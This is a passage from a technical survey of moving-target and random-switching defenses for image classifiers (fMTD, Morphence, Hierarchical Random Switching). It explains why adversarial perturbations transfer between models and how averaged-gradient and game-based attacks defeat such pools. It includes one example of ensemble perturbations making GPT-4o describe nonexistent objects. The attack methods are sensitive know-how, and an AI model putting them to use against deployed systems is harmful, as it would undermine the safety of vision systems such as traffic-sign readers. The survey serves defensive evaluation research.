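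Wang and colleagues recognized that these results could come from gradient masking, because the gradients vary a great deal from one path to another. To check, they ran an averaged attack that used the mean gradient of ten randomly sampled paths at each step. This raised the success rate only slightly, and using more than ten samples didn't help. Attacks on one fixed path did worse than the ordinary attack. This is the most demanding test of any system in this section, and it suggests that the switching provides some real protection.

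The attack may still have been too crude. Its listed PGD step size is 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, more than three times the budget of 8/255. If the attack used the standard sign update, every step would push each pixel past its limit and the projection would return it to the edge of the allowed range, so the attack could never try a smaller change. PGD normally takes steps much smaller than the budget, and smaller steps might have found more adversarial examples here.

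A smaller experiment in the same paper compared switching parts of a network with switching whole networks. Each block had five channels, so a system with one block was a pool of five complete networks. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 under CW-PGD.

| Blocks | Paths | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 4/255 | Attack success, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 78.78 | 46.7 | 85.5 |
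| 2 | 25 | 78.74 | 35.6 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 125 | 74.92 | 33.7 | 65.9 |

Splitting the networks once created five times as many paths, but at the larger budget it lowered the attack's success by only four points. A third block helped more but reduced clean accuracy by almost four points.

To compare defenses, the group divides the increase in failed attacks by the loss of clean accuracy. Hierarchical switching scores about 35 against PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with about 7 for adversarial training. The score helps show how little accuracy the system loses, but it doesn't measure robustness, because a defense with a very small accuracy loss can score well while still failing against most attacks.

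### Making members after deployment

In all these systems, an attacker who obtains a copy of the pool can study every member. Song and colleagues try to prevent this with fMTD, a defense for cameras in cars and other devices. A manufacturer usually installs the same network in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract the network and prepare adversarial examples for all the others. With fMTD, each car makes its own private pool members from the factory network.

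The car adds random noise to each of the factory network's weights, in proportion to the range of values in that layer. It then retrains the noisy copy until accuracy on a separate set of images has not improved for five passes through the data. Retraining took 11–18 passes, compared with 22–44 for a network trained from scratch. An embedded computer made 20 traffic-sign classifiers this way in about 45 minutes. A car could do this while charging overnight and replace the oldest networks in its pool.

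fMTD hides much more from the attacker than random switching does, because the attacker doesn't know any model's weights, and those weights differ from car to car. Also unlike random switching, fMTD has all 20 models classify each image and uses the most common answer. Disagreement among the models serves as a warning, and the car can then ask the driver to identify the sign. HybridMTD takes a majority vote among a random subset of its models.

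Running 20 networks on every image is slow, so Song and colleagues added a way to stop early. The system starts with three randomly chosen networks and adds more one at a time until enough agree. When all had to agree, the system used an average of 4.1 networks for a clean traffic sign and 13.4 for an adversarial one.

With enough noise before retraining, the majority was right on about 98% of adversarial images from both CIFAR-10 and the traffic sign collection. MNIST results were lower, but training members from scratch brought them close to 100%. The alarm was far more practical for traffic signs, where accepting a 4% false alarm rate let the system and a human together stop nearly every attack. On CIFAR-10, more than 20% of clean photographs caused false alarms when any disagreement triggered the alarm.

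The attacker in these tests made every adversarial example on the factory network, using the smallest margin. The noisy copies that Zhou and colleagues tested also did fairly well at that margin but failed at the next larger one. Retraining should make members differ more than noise alone does, but Song and colleagues found that larger perturbations transferred more often to new CIFAR-10 networks. The 98% may therefore fall considerably against a stronger attack on the same factory network. Song and colleagues left attacks designed for fMTD to future work.

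### Pools that expire

Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, replace the whole pool after it has answered a set number of queries. Like fMTD, Morphence makes its members from a trained base network:

1. It adds random noise to the base network's weights.
2. It retrains each noisy copy on a different version of the training images, for example with the images rotated or shifted. If the copy doesn't regain enough accuracy, Morphence starts again with less noise.
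3. It gives some of the members adversarial training.

The different training images make the members only slightly less alike. Without adversarial training, the share of FGSM examples that transferred between CIFAR-10 members fell from 95% to 86%. Adversarially training every member would lower the pool's clean accuracy, so Morphence trains only some of them this way. In pools of four, adversarial examples also transferred least when two or three members, rather than all four, were adversarially trained.

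Morphence then runs every member on each input and returns the most confident member's answer. The idea is that ordinary members will be most confident on clean images, while adversarially trained members will do better on adversarial ones. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a pool of ten members, eight of them adversarially trained, was 84.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a single adversarially trained network.

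But choosing by confidence is not random switching. Until the pool expires, the attacker faces one fixed classifier, as with a voting ensemble. If member $i$ gives class $c$ the probability $p_i(c\mid x)$, the system makes an error whenever

$$\max_i\max_{c\neq y}p_i(c\mid x+\delta)>\max_i p_i(y\mid x+\delta).$$

An attacker can therefore influence which member's prediction Morphence uses. Suppose a perturbation makes one of ten members 95% confident in a wrong class, while the other nine are 90% confident in the right one. A majority vote would give the right answer and a uniform random draw would be wrong 10% of the time, but Morphence would be wrong every time. A white-box attacker who knows the pool could run PGD on the difference between the two sides of the inequality.

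What does change is the pool. Morphence keeps a stock of finished pools and activates a new one when the current pool reaches its query budget, $Q_{\max}$. If the stock contains $K$ pools, each query takes time $T_q$ and making a pool takes time $T_n$, then the stock lasts until the next pool is ready only if

$$K\,Q_{\max}\,T_q>T_n.$$

A smaller budget gives the attacker less time with each pool, so Amich and Eshete set it as low as this condition allows. Suppose a new pool takes an hour to make, a query takes 10 milliseconds and five pools are in stock. The lowest budget is then about 72,000 queries. Under constant traffic, the system would use up a pool every 12 minutes but make only one an hour, so the stock would shrink and the budget would have to rise toward 360,000 queries. The experiments avoided this problem because all five pools existed before the first query and each answered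 only 1,000 queries.

The table compares the accuracies, in percent, of Morphence and a single adversarially trained network. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates gradients by querying the model with many slightly different versions of an image. For the last two rows, the attacker trained a substitute network on the target's predictions. The budget was 0.3 for both datasets, which is very large for color photographs.

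| Attack | MNIST, single network | MNIST, Morphence | CIFAR-10, single network | CIFAR-10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17 | 99.04 | 75.37 | 84.64 |
| FGSM | 42.38 | 71.43 | 36.62 | 36.44 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 97.75 | 1.34 | 44.50 |
| SPSA | 59.43 | 97.77 | 59.08 | 60.85 |
| FGSM on a substitute | 72.75 | 74.06 | 39.26 | 39.75 |
| Carlini–Wagner on a substitute | 98.63 | 98.82 | 54.72 | 58.12 |

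Morphence's largest gains, under the Carlini–Wagner attack, come from an uneven comparison. Amich and Eshete call the attack white-box, but against Morphence the attacker knew only the base network, not the pool's members. The single network's accuracy of 0% suggests that the attacker had direct access to that network. When the attacker used a substitute model against both defenses, Morphence's lead on MNIST shrank from almost 98 points to 0.2.

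The SPSA result on MNIST is more impressive, because that attack queried Morphence itself and the pool still led by 38 points. On CIFAR-10 the lead was less than two points. Adversarial training seems to explain much of the improvement against FGSM. A four-member MNIST pool trained without it scored only about 18%, compared with 10% for the undefended network.

Amich and Eshete tested renewal separately, by attacking the first pool with SPSA and submitting the successful adversarial examples to the four later pools. About 87% of the examples failed on MNIST, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10. An attacker who had fooled one CIFAR-10 pool could therefore reuse most of the images after that pool expired. Replacing pools more often wouldn't solve this, because the new models share most of the old ones' weaknesses.

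### What the attackers knew

The table lists the most informed attacker that each group tested.

| System | Source | Pool | Who answers | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random whole networks | Zhou and colleagues | 10–50 networks, 100 in one test | One random member | One member, or 10 of the 100 |
| MulDef | *MULDEF* | Up to 5 models | One random member | "White-box"; the abstract doesn't say how many members |
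| Block Switching | Wang and colleagues | 1–9 channels | One random channel | All channels, without averaging |
| Hierarchical Random Switching | Wang and colleagues | Up to 30 × 30 channels | One random path | All channels, averaging ten gradients per step |
| fMTD | Song and colleagues | 20 networks | Majority | Factory network only |
| Morphence | Amich and Eshete | 5 pools of 10 networks | Most confident member | Base network, or answers to queries |

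The results from Zhou and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Amich and Eshete mainly show how well perturbations transfer from a network the attacker knows to networks the attacker doesn't know. None of the three groups reported a white-box attack on the whole pool.

Two CIFAR-10 experiments suggest how much the attacker's knowledge of the pool matters. Both used networks with the same layer sizes and almost the same perturbation budget. Zhou and colleagues found that a pool of ten kept 71.7% accuracy under targeted PGD with a budget of 0.03 when the attacker knew one member. Wang and colleagues found that CW-PGD put 85.5% of images into the attacker's chosen class when the attacker could use all five members of a pool of complete networks. Knowledge doesn't explain the whole difference, because Zhou and colleagues also used a weaker attack, which took only ten steps and left even the known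 network with 43.5% accuracy.

Keeping the members secret, as fMTD and Morphence do, is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an attack on the whole pool. Song and colleagues assume that the attacker may have the factory network, the training data and a description of the method. Such an attacker could make 20 members of their own and run an averaged attack on them. The resulting perturbations would work on the real pool to the extent that the two sets of members share weaknesses. Morphence's CIFAR-10 pools, made separately from one base network, shared enough weaknesses that about 79% of successful adversarial examples still worked on later pools.

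## Why does a perturbation made for one model fool others?

Adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task usually rely on the same patterns in the data, so a change that disturbs those patterns can affect all of them. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) traces the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples made for one network also fooled the same kind of network trained on different data. Papernot and colleagues then fooled networks with other architectures and even classifiers built with other learning algorithms. The models in a switching defense's pool usually differ in these same ways, so an adversarial example made for one can also fool others.

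A pool of models may not be safe even when transfer rates are low. The transfer rate measures how often a perturbation made for one model also fools another, but a different perturbation might fool both.

### Similar gradients

In an early explanation from 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input and that models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *RobustBlack* (2024) still lists this similarity among the proposed causes.

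A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x$. An attacker who changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves this score by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$. This sum can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. The same perturbation moves the score of a second classifier with weights $v$ by $\epsilon\sum_j\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,v_j$. If all the weights have the same size, and $w$ and $v$ agree in sign for 80% of the pixel values, the second score moves 60% as far as the first, because the other 20% of the changes push it in the opposite direction.

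In a nonlinear network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analyzed an attacker who builds a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it on another, the target. If the attacker moves the input a distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss $L_t$ rises by approximately

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_t\|\cos\theta,$$

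where $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Transfer therefore depends on how closely the gradients align and on how steeply the target's loss rises. A target with small gradients can resist a perturbation even when the alignment is good.

A perturbation also tends to transfer better when the surrogate's loss is smooth. A complex model often has a bumpy loss, and PGD can stop at a peak that may be missing even from a model of the same type trained on a different sample. Simpler models tend to have smoother losses, which lead the attack toward changes that also work on other models. Demontis and colleagues found support for this in tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces. Making the models in a pool more complex therefore doesn't necessarily protect them, since an attacker can build the perturbation on a simpler model.

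These factors describe how well perturbations transfer on average. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Katzir and Elovici found in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen model. This is a serious problem for a black-box attacker with only one try, but a white-box attacker can test the example on a copy of every member.

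### Nearby boundaries

An input usually has many adversarial perturbations, and two models can share many of them. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another could fool a network on the same MNIST digit. If a fraction $a$ of the full gradient step's effect is enough to cause an error, a linear approximation allows at most $\lfloor 1/a^2\rfloor$ such directions. For example, the limit is 44 when $a=0.15$.

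On average, 44.28 directions per digit fooled a small fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. On average, 15.18 fooled the first network and only 2.24 fooled both. Even so, random combinations fooled the second network 63% of the time. The perturbations were large, with a Euclidean length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1 if spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels.

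Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far they had to push a digit before each model changed its classification. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was only 0.32. An attack of length 5 easily crosses both. An early form of adversarial training widened the gap to 0.63, still far too little to stop the attack. A perturbation that goes well past one boundary is likely to cross the other, which helps explain why Zhou and colleagues found that larger margins transferred better.

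Some perturbations don't require a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues trained models to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted each digit toward the average image of the other class. People could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. An accurate model has to separate the average 3 from the average 7, so moving an image along the line between them is likely to change the model's output. The convolutional network's smaller drop suggests that architecture can weaken this effect without removing it.

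### Fragile features in the data

These measurements don't explain why independently trained models have similar boundaries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the cause is in the data. For labels $y=\pm1$, they call a feature $g(x)$ useful if $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$ is clearly positive, meaning it helps predict the class. A useful feature is robust if $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y\,g(x+\delta)]$ stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation, and non-robust otherwise. A non-robust feature might be a faint texture that people never notice but that reliably separates cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

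Standard training rewards accuracy, so it favors networks that use such features. Two networks trained on the same kind of data will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses these shared features will fool both.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images so that a standard network assigned each one to a chosen wrong class. They then relabeled each image with that wrong class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

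The new network was 63.3% accurate when the wrong classes were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing. In a second version, the wrong classes followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become cats, and the network still reached 43.7%. The small changes must have contained real information about the classes. I find the second version especially convincing because the visible features pointed to the wrong answers, so a network that had learned only those features would have done worse than chance.

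To link this theory to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabeled images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. When the same architectures were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabeled images. This is what the theory predicts, though five architectures are a small sample.

Shared features don't explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network but were designed not to transfer to others, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful. Some perturbations apparently exploit quirks of a single model. A defender who switches models would like attackers to use only these, but attackers can choose to exploit weaknesses that the models share.

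### What happens when the defender varies the models

This explains why several common ways to diversify a pool work poorly. A new random seed changes the starting weights, but the network still learns from the same data. If a defender splits a large training set at random, both halves contain nearly the same patterns. A new architecture may make different features easier to learn, so it can reduce transfer more, but the same fragile features still help it fit the data.

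Recent work supports this view. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on normally trained image networks often depend on small regions that matter mainly to the source network. They still transferred well between closely related networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, or a tiny and a medium-sized vision transformer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends heavily on the pair of models. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. Pools like those of fMTD and Morphence have both kinds of similarity because their members all start from one trained network.

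Transfer can be much weaker between models with very different training. *RobustBlack* describes earlier results in which perturbations made on ordinary networks failed on adversarially trained ones. But *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained networks were the best surrogates for making perturbations that transfer, apparently because attacks on them change broader, more meaningful parts of the image. Adding an adversarially trained model to a pool may therefore block perturbations made on the ordinary models while giving a white-box attacker a better surrogate.

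Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, also transfer poorly. *Adversarial Examples* describes tests on ImageNet in which they transferred far less often than perturbations that only had to cause some error. Two networks may both misclassify a dog, one as a wolf and the other as a fox. Low targeted transfer can therefore hide errors, as can the targeted tests of Block Switching.

### Accidental and deliberate joint failure

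For a given input, let $S_1$ be the set of allowed perturbations that fool the first member, and $S_2$ the set that fools the second. An attack on the first member finds one perturbation in $S_1$, and a transfer test checks whether it is also in $S_2$. If $S_1\cap S_2$ is nonempty, some perturbation fools both members, but a transfer test may easily miss it.

Fooling two models can take a much larger perturbation when the attacker aims at only one of them. Suppose two linear classifiers both classify an input correctly, each has its boundary a distance $r$ away, and their weight vectors form an angle $\theta$. An attacker who moves directly toward the first boundary must travel $r/\cos\theta$ to cross both. An attacker who moves in the direction halfway between the two needs only $r/\cos(\theta/2)$.

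| Angle between the models | Distance needed when aiming at one | Distance needed when aiming at both |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | $1.00r$ | $1.00r$ |
| 30° | $1.15r$ | $1.04r$ |
| 60° | $2.00r$ | $1.15r$ |
| 90° | Never fools the second | $1.41r$ |
| 120° | Never fools the second | $2.00r$ |

At 90°, an attack on one classifier has no effect on the other, so the measured transfer rate would be zero. With a budget of $1.5r$, the attacker can still fool both every time. With only $1.2r$, the attacker can fool either one but not both, which makes this a matching-pennies input. The transfer rate is zero in both cases, so the defender can't use it to tell whether switching will help.

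Tramèr and colleagues produced the same effect in trained models. They altered two center pixels in MNIST images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can classify the digits perfectly by multiplying the two values. Ordinary perturbations fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the center pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, but combining them fooled both models. Before they added the pattern, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two types of model.

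This dataset was artificial, designed to make the models learn different things, but it still disproves the idea that models with different weaknesses must be hard to fool together. Tables of attacks on individual members, such as MTDeep's, don't show how hard the members are to fool together.

### Do diverse models fail independently?

If the models in a pool failed independently, one might expect a large pool to be very hard to attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this argument. A Rashomon set contains the models of a given type that perform nearly as well as the best one. The paper suggests that an organization keep such a set and switch to a different model after an attack, or rotate among several from the start.

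One of their theorems considers a majority vote among an odd number $k$ of members. If a perturbation fools each member with probability at most $p<1/2$, and the failures are independent, the vote is wrong with probability at most

$$\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^k.$$

At $p=0.2$, this bound on the error is $0.8^k$, which falls exponentially as the pool grows, from about 8.6% for 11 members to 0.9% for 21.

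Random switching gets no such benefit. Its expected error is the average of the members' error rates, whether or not their failures are independent. If every member fails 20% of the time, a randomly chosen member also fails 20% of the time, whether there are 11 members or 1,000.

Independence is also an unrealistic assumption. Some images are ambiguous and lie close to every model's boundary, so the members tend to fail on the same ones. Hsu and colleagues prove a second bound for members whose failures have a pairwise correlation of at most $\rho$:

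$$\frac{V}{V+k\,(1/2-p)^2},\qquad\text{where } V=p(1-p)\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big).$$

With $p=0.2$, this bound levels off as the defender adds members, at about 15% for $\rho=0.1$ and about 35% for $\rho=0.3$. The true error may be lower, but it is no longer guaranteed to fall exponentially with the number of members.

A more basic problem is that both theorems assume a fixed rule for making the perturbation, and $p$ and $\rho$ describe how the models respond to that rule. An attacker can instead search for a perturbation that makes the models fail together.

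Suppose that each perturbation fools each of 11 members independently with probability 0.2. The chance that it fools at least six is about 1.2%. If the attacker tests 300 perturbations with independent results, the chance that at least one fools six or more members is about 97%. That perturbation defeats a majority vote and fools a uniform random draw with probability at least 6/11, or about 55%, instead of the expected 20%. Following gradients is a far more efficient way to find such a perturbation than trying them at random.

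Hsu and colleagues recognize that attackers may target several models, and they tested such an attack on small decision trees. They chose up to ten trees that disagreed as much as possible, then searched for inputs that would fool all of them at once. As they added trees, the attack became less effective, even against the tree it fooled most often. So some sets of models have few weaknesses in common. But an attacker facing a random draw doesn't need to fool every tree and could instead try to fool as many as possible. Attacking the trees also required an exponential-time search, whereas an attacker can combine the gradients of several neural networks with fairly little computation.

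The image experiment by Hsu and colleagues is less favorable to the defense. It used ten models that shared a pretrained backbone and classified animals by first predicting their attributes. Accuracy was 97.27% on clean images. PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered it to 43.95% on the attacked model and 61.68% on the other nine. They describe this as poor transfer, and switching to another model did recover almost 18 percentage points. But the other models still lost about two thirds as much accuracy as the attacked model, even though the attack was not designed for them. If the defender drew one of the ten at random, the expected accuracy would be about 60%, and an attack designed for all ten could lower it further.

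### Perturbations made on many models

The more models attackers use to build a perturbation, the more likely it is to fool a model they have never seen. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested attacks meant to make a target network choose a particular wrong class. The attacks succeeded more often as the number of surrogates, the models used to build the perturbation, grew from 4 to 10 to 20. With 20 surrogates, 54% of the attacks fooled an unseen VGG-19 network on the first query.

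Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, extended this to 64 surrogates with many different architectures. They attacked seven networks outside that group, including newer types, with a budget of 8/255. The success rate of targeted attacks followed

$$\text{success rate}=a\log T+C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $a$ and $C$ depend on the target and the setting. Going from 1 surrogate to 2 therefore helps about as much as going from 32 to 64. Using more surrogates raised success by over 30% against ordinary classifiers and over 20% against adversarially trained ones. Untargeted attacks followed the same pattern, but Liu and colleagues had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to measure it, because larger budgets quickly brought success close to 100%.

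The perturbations also looked more like the attacker's target class as the number of surrogates grew. This fits the explanation based on shared features, since a change that works on many models can't depend on the quirks of one. Keeping the members secret therefore gives less protection against an attacker with many varied surrogates. When the group used 12 image encoders as surrogates and a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned a nonexistent cat for 99% of the images and a nonexistent car for 52%.

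Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks often point in conflicting directions. As the number of models grows, the average gradient shrinks toward zero, and a simple attack that follows it stalls. Algorithms that reduce this conflict kept improving with more models. If a simple averaged attack does badly against a large pool, the cause may be canceling gradients rather than a lack of shared weaknesses.

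## How does an attacker aim at the whole pool without knowing which model will answer?

An attacker who knows every model in the pool and its sampling probability can calculate how often any perturbation would fool the pool, then search for the one that fools it most often. The search is difficult because standard PGD works on a single fixed network.

### How switching misleads a simple attack

Suppose the attacker runs ordinary PGD on the defender's code, which draws a new member each time it computes a gradient. The pool has two equally likely members, and their gradients have opposite signs at 40% of the pixel values. At the other 60%, every step goes in the same direction, so ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ reach the full budget of $\epsilon$. Where the signs differ, the perturbation moves back and forth at random, and the typical net change after ten steps is only about $0.3\epsilon$.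 Taking the sign also discards useful information about the gradient's size, since each draw moves a pixel equally far even if one member's gradient there is ten times as steep as the other's.

A low success rate may then result from the attack's wandering and be little evidence of the pool's robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this problem "stochastic gradients" and treats it as a form of gradient masking. Its remedy, expectation over transformation, maximizes the expected result over the defender's random choices. At each step, the attacker samples several of those choices, averages the gradients and moves along the average.

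"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on some kind of gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the six drops random neurons from the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step computed from a single random draw. Averaging the gradients from ten draws at each step cut the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

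Another defense randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy on ImageNet at 32.8%, and they dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the perturbations had overfitted to the fixed set. When they optimized over the full distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the system was wrong ten times out of ten.

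This collapse makes any robustness figure from a single-draw attack unreliable. It doesn't prove that a pool of separately trained models would do equally badly, because both defenses randomize one network, whose variants share nearly all their weights. Separately trained models may share fewer weaknesses.

### The exact gradient of a pool

Random resizing has too many possible outcomes to try them all at every step, but a pool has only $n$ members. As Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, the attacker can therefore calculate the expectation exactly, without sampling. The gradient of the expected loss is

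$$g=\nabla_x\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,L(f_i(x+\delta),y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\nabla_x L(f_i(x+\delta),y).$$

The attacker runs the current image through every member, computes each member's gradient, weights it by that member's sampling probability and adds up the weighted gradients. With $n$ members, each PGD step needs $n$ backward passes (the computations that produce gradients), so a 40-step attack on five members needs 200. As Athalye and colleagues stress, this extra work doesn't make the pool more robust, because the adversarial examples still exist. Sampling is still useful for a system with many combinations, such as the 900 paths of Hierarchical Random Switching.

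An averaged attack can combine the members in three ways. The formula above averages their losses. The attacker can also average the probabilities that the members give to each class, or their logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities, and then compute one loss from the average:

$$-\log\sum_i\alpha_i\,p_i(y\mid x+\delta)\qquad\text{or}\qquad L\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\,z_i(x+\delta),\,y\Big).$$

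Let $p_i$ be the probability member $i$ gives the right class, and $z_i$ its vector of logits. The choice of what to average affects which members the attack concentrates on. With two classes, let $m_i$ be the margin, the right class's logit minus the wrong one's. All three attacks move along a weighted sum of the directions that lower these margins. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the weights are proportional to $\alpha_i(1-p_i)$ for averaged losses, $\alpha_i p_i(1-p_i)$ for averaged probabilities and $\alpha_i$ for averaged logits. The table gives each member's share of the total weight for three equally likely members.

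| What the attacker averages | Member already fooled ($p=0.1$) | Undecided member ($p=0.6$) | Confident member ($p=0.99$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 68.7% | 30.5% | 0.8% |
| Probabilities | 26.5% | 70.6% | 2.9% |
| Logits | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Averaging losses puts two thirds of the weight on a member that the perturbation already fools. Averaging probabilities puts the most weight on the undecided member, which is often sensible. Both methods put almost no weight on the confident member. Averaging logits weights the three equally, though a member with steeper logits still has more influence.

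Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) averaged the members' losses in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, while *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) recommends averaging logits as the more efficient attack. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) explain why no choice of objective is fully reliable. The ideal objective counts the members that a perturbation fools, but a count changes in jumps, so PGD has no slope to follow. An attack that uses any of the smooth substitutes above moves along a positive combination of the members' gradients. This works if the members can fail together in roughly that direction. Otherwise, the attack may miss perturbations that fool some of them.

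### Attacks on several models at once

Some of the first large tests of averaged attacks aimed instead to fool a network outside the group. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) used five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, averaged the probabilities of four networks to build each perturbation, and tested it on the fifth. (A different team later measured attacks built on 64 surrogates.)

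Perturbations built on four networks cut the fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and 6% when any error counted, depending on which network was left out. Perturbations built on one network had left the others with 5% to 39% accuracy. Targeted attacks gained even more from using four networks. They made the fifth network choose the attacker's class for 11% to 46% of the photographs, compared with 0% to 4% for attacks built on a single network.

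For a switching defense, the results on the four known networks are more relevant. The untargeted attacks reduced all four to 0% accuracy, so a random draw among them would have failed on every photograph. However, the perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 17 on the scale of 0 to 255. Under the usual budget of 8, no pixel value can change by more than 8, and the pool might have kept some accuracy. The targeted attacks succeeded 63% to 99% of the time on networks they were built on. They sometimes failed because raising the average probability of a class doesn't make it the top prediction of every network in the pool.

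Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other. If four such gradients have equal length, a small step along their average raises each network's loss half as much as a step of the same length along that network's own gradient. This helps explain why their one-step attacks on the group worked less well than their 100-step attacks.

The same perturbations also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and class names the attackers did not know. Clarifai gave unrelated labels to 76% of 100 targeted images built on four networks, compared with 57% of those built on VGG-16 alone. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) built perturbations on the averaged logits of four ordinary ImageNet networks. These perturbations fooled eight defenses 82% of the time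 on average, without using any information about those defenses.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defenses could make a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each and measured distortion as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The combination most like a switching pool had 21 MNIST classifiers: one generalist that knew all ten digits and 20 specialists that each knew only some. The designers expected no perturbation to fool them all. The attackers added up the losses of every member that knew the target digit and minimized the total. On every image, they got all those members to choose the target. The average distortion was 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

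The second combination, feature squeezing, compares a network's predictions on an image and on simplified copies of it, and flags the image if they differ. On MNIST, an attacker needed a distortion of 3.86 to get past the system's strongest component and 4.76 to get past the full system. The third combines three unrelated detectors of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it raised the required distortion from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18.

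The detectors also show that low transfer rates can mislead. Perturbations made to evade one detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, yet an attack on all three needed only 60% more distortion than an attack on the undefended network. Warren He and colleagues call the combinations weak because the changes remained hard to see. But the 60% increase, like the 81% increase for the specialists, is a real obstacle for an attacker with a strict distortion budget. If that budget falls between the distortion needed to attack the undefended network and that needed to attack the combination, some inputs could still be matching-pennies inputs.

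### Perdomo and Singer's game

MTDeep needs a finished list of attacks before it can calculate the odds. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, instead generate new attacks as the calculation goes on. They treat each input as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender picks odds $p$ over $n$ classifiers, and the attacker picks odds $q$ over perturbations within the budget. The payoff to the attacker is the probability of an error:

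$$M(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{i\sim p,\;v\sim q}\big[\mathbf{1}[f_i(x+v)\neq y]\big].$$

Their attacker doesn't know the defender's odds, and so looks for a mixture of perturbations that does as well as possible against any odds. This is the reason to randomize, which an attacker facing known odds doesn't have. The calculation uses multiplicative weights, a standard method for solving zero-sum games:

1. Give every member the same weight.
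2. Find a perturbation $v_t$ that maximizes the expected error under the current weights. This is called the best response.
3. Multiply each member's weight by $(1-\beta)^{M(i,v_t)}$ and rescale the weights so that they sum to one. The constant $\beta$ is small, and $M(i,v_t)$ is 1 if the perturbation fools member $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Repeat for $T$ rounds, then use one of the $T$ perturbations at random.

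After each round, the method lowers the weight of the members it fooled, so the next perturbation focuses on the members it did not fool. On a matching-pennies input with two members, the method soon alternates between the two perturbations, and each member fails about half the time. If every round finds the exact best perturbation for the current weights, the result for $n$ members is within $\Delta$ of the best possible value after about $4\ln n/\Delta^2$ rounds. For five members and $\Delta=0.1$, that is 644 rounds, though 30 were enough in the experiments.

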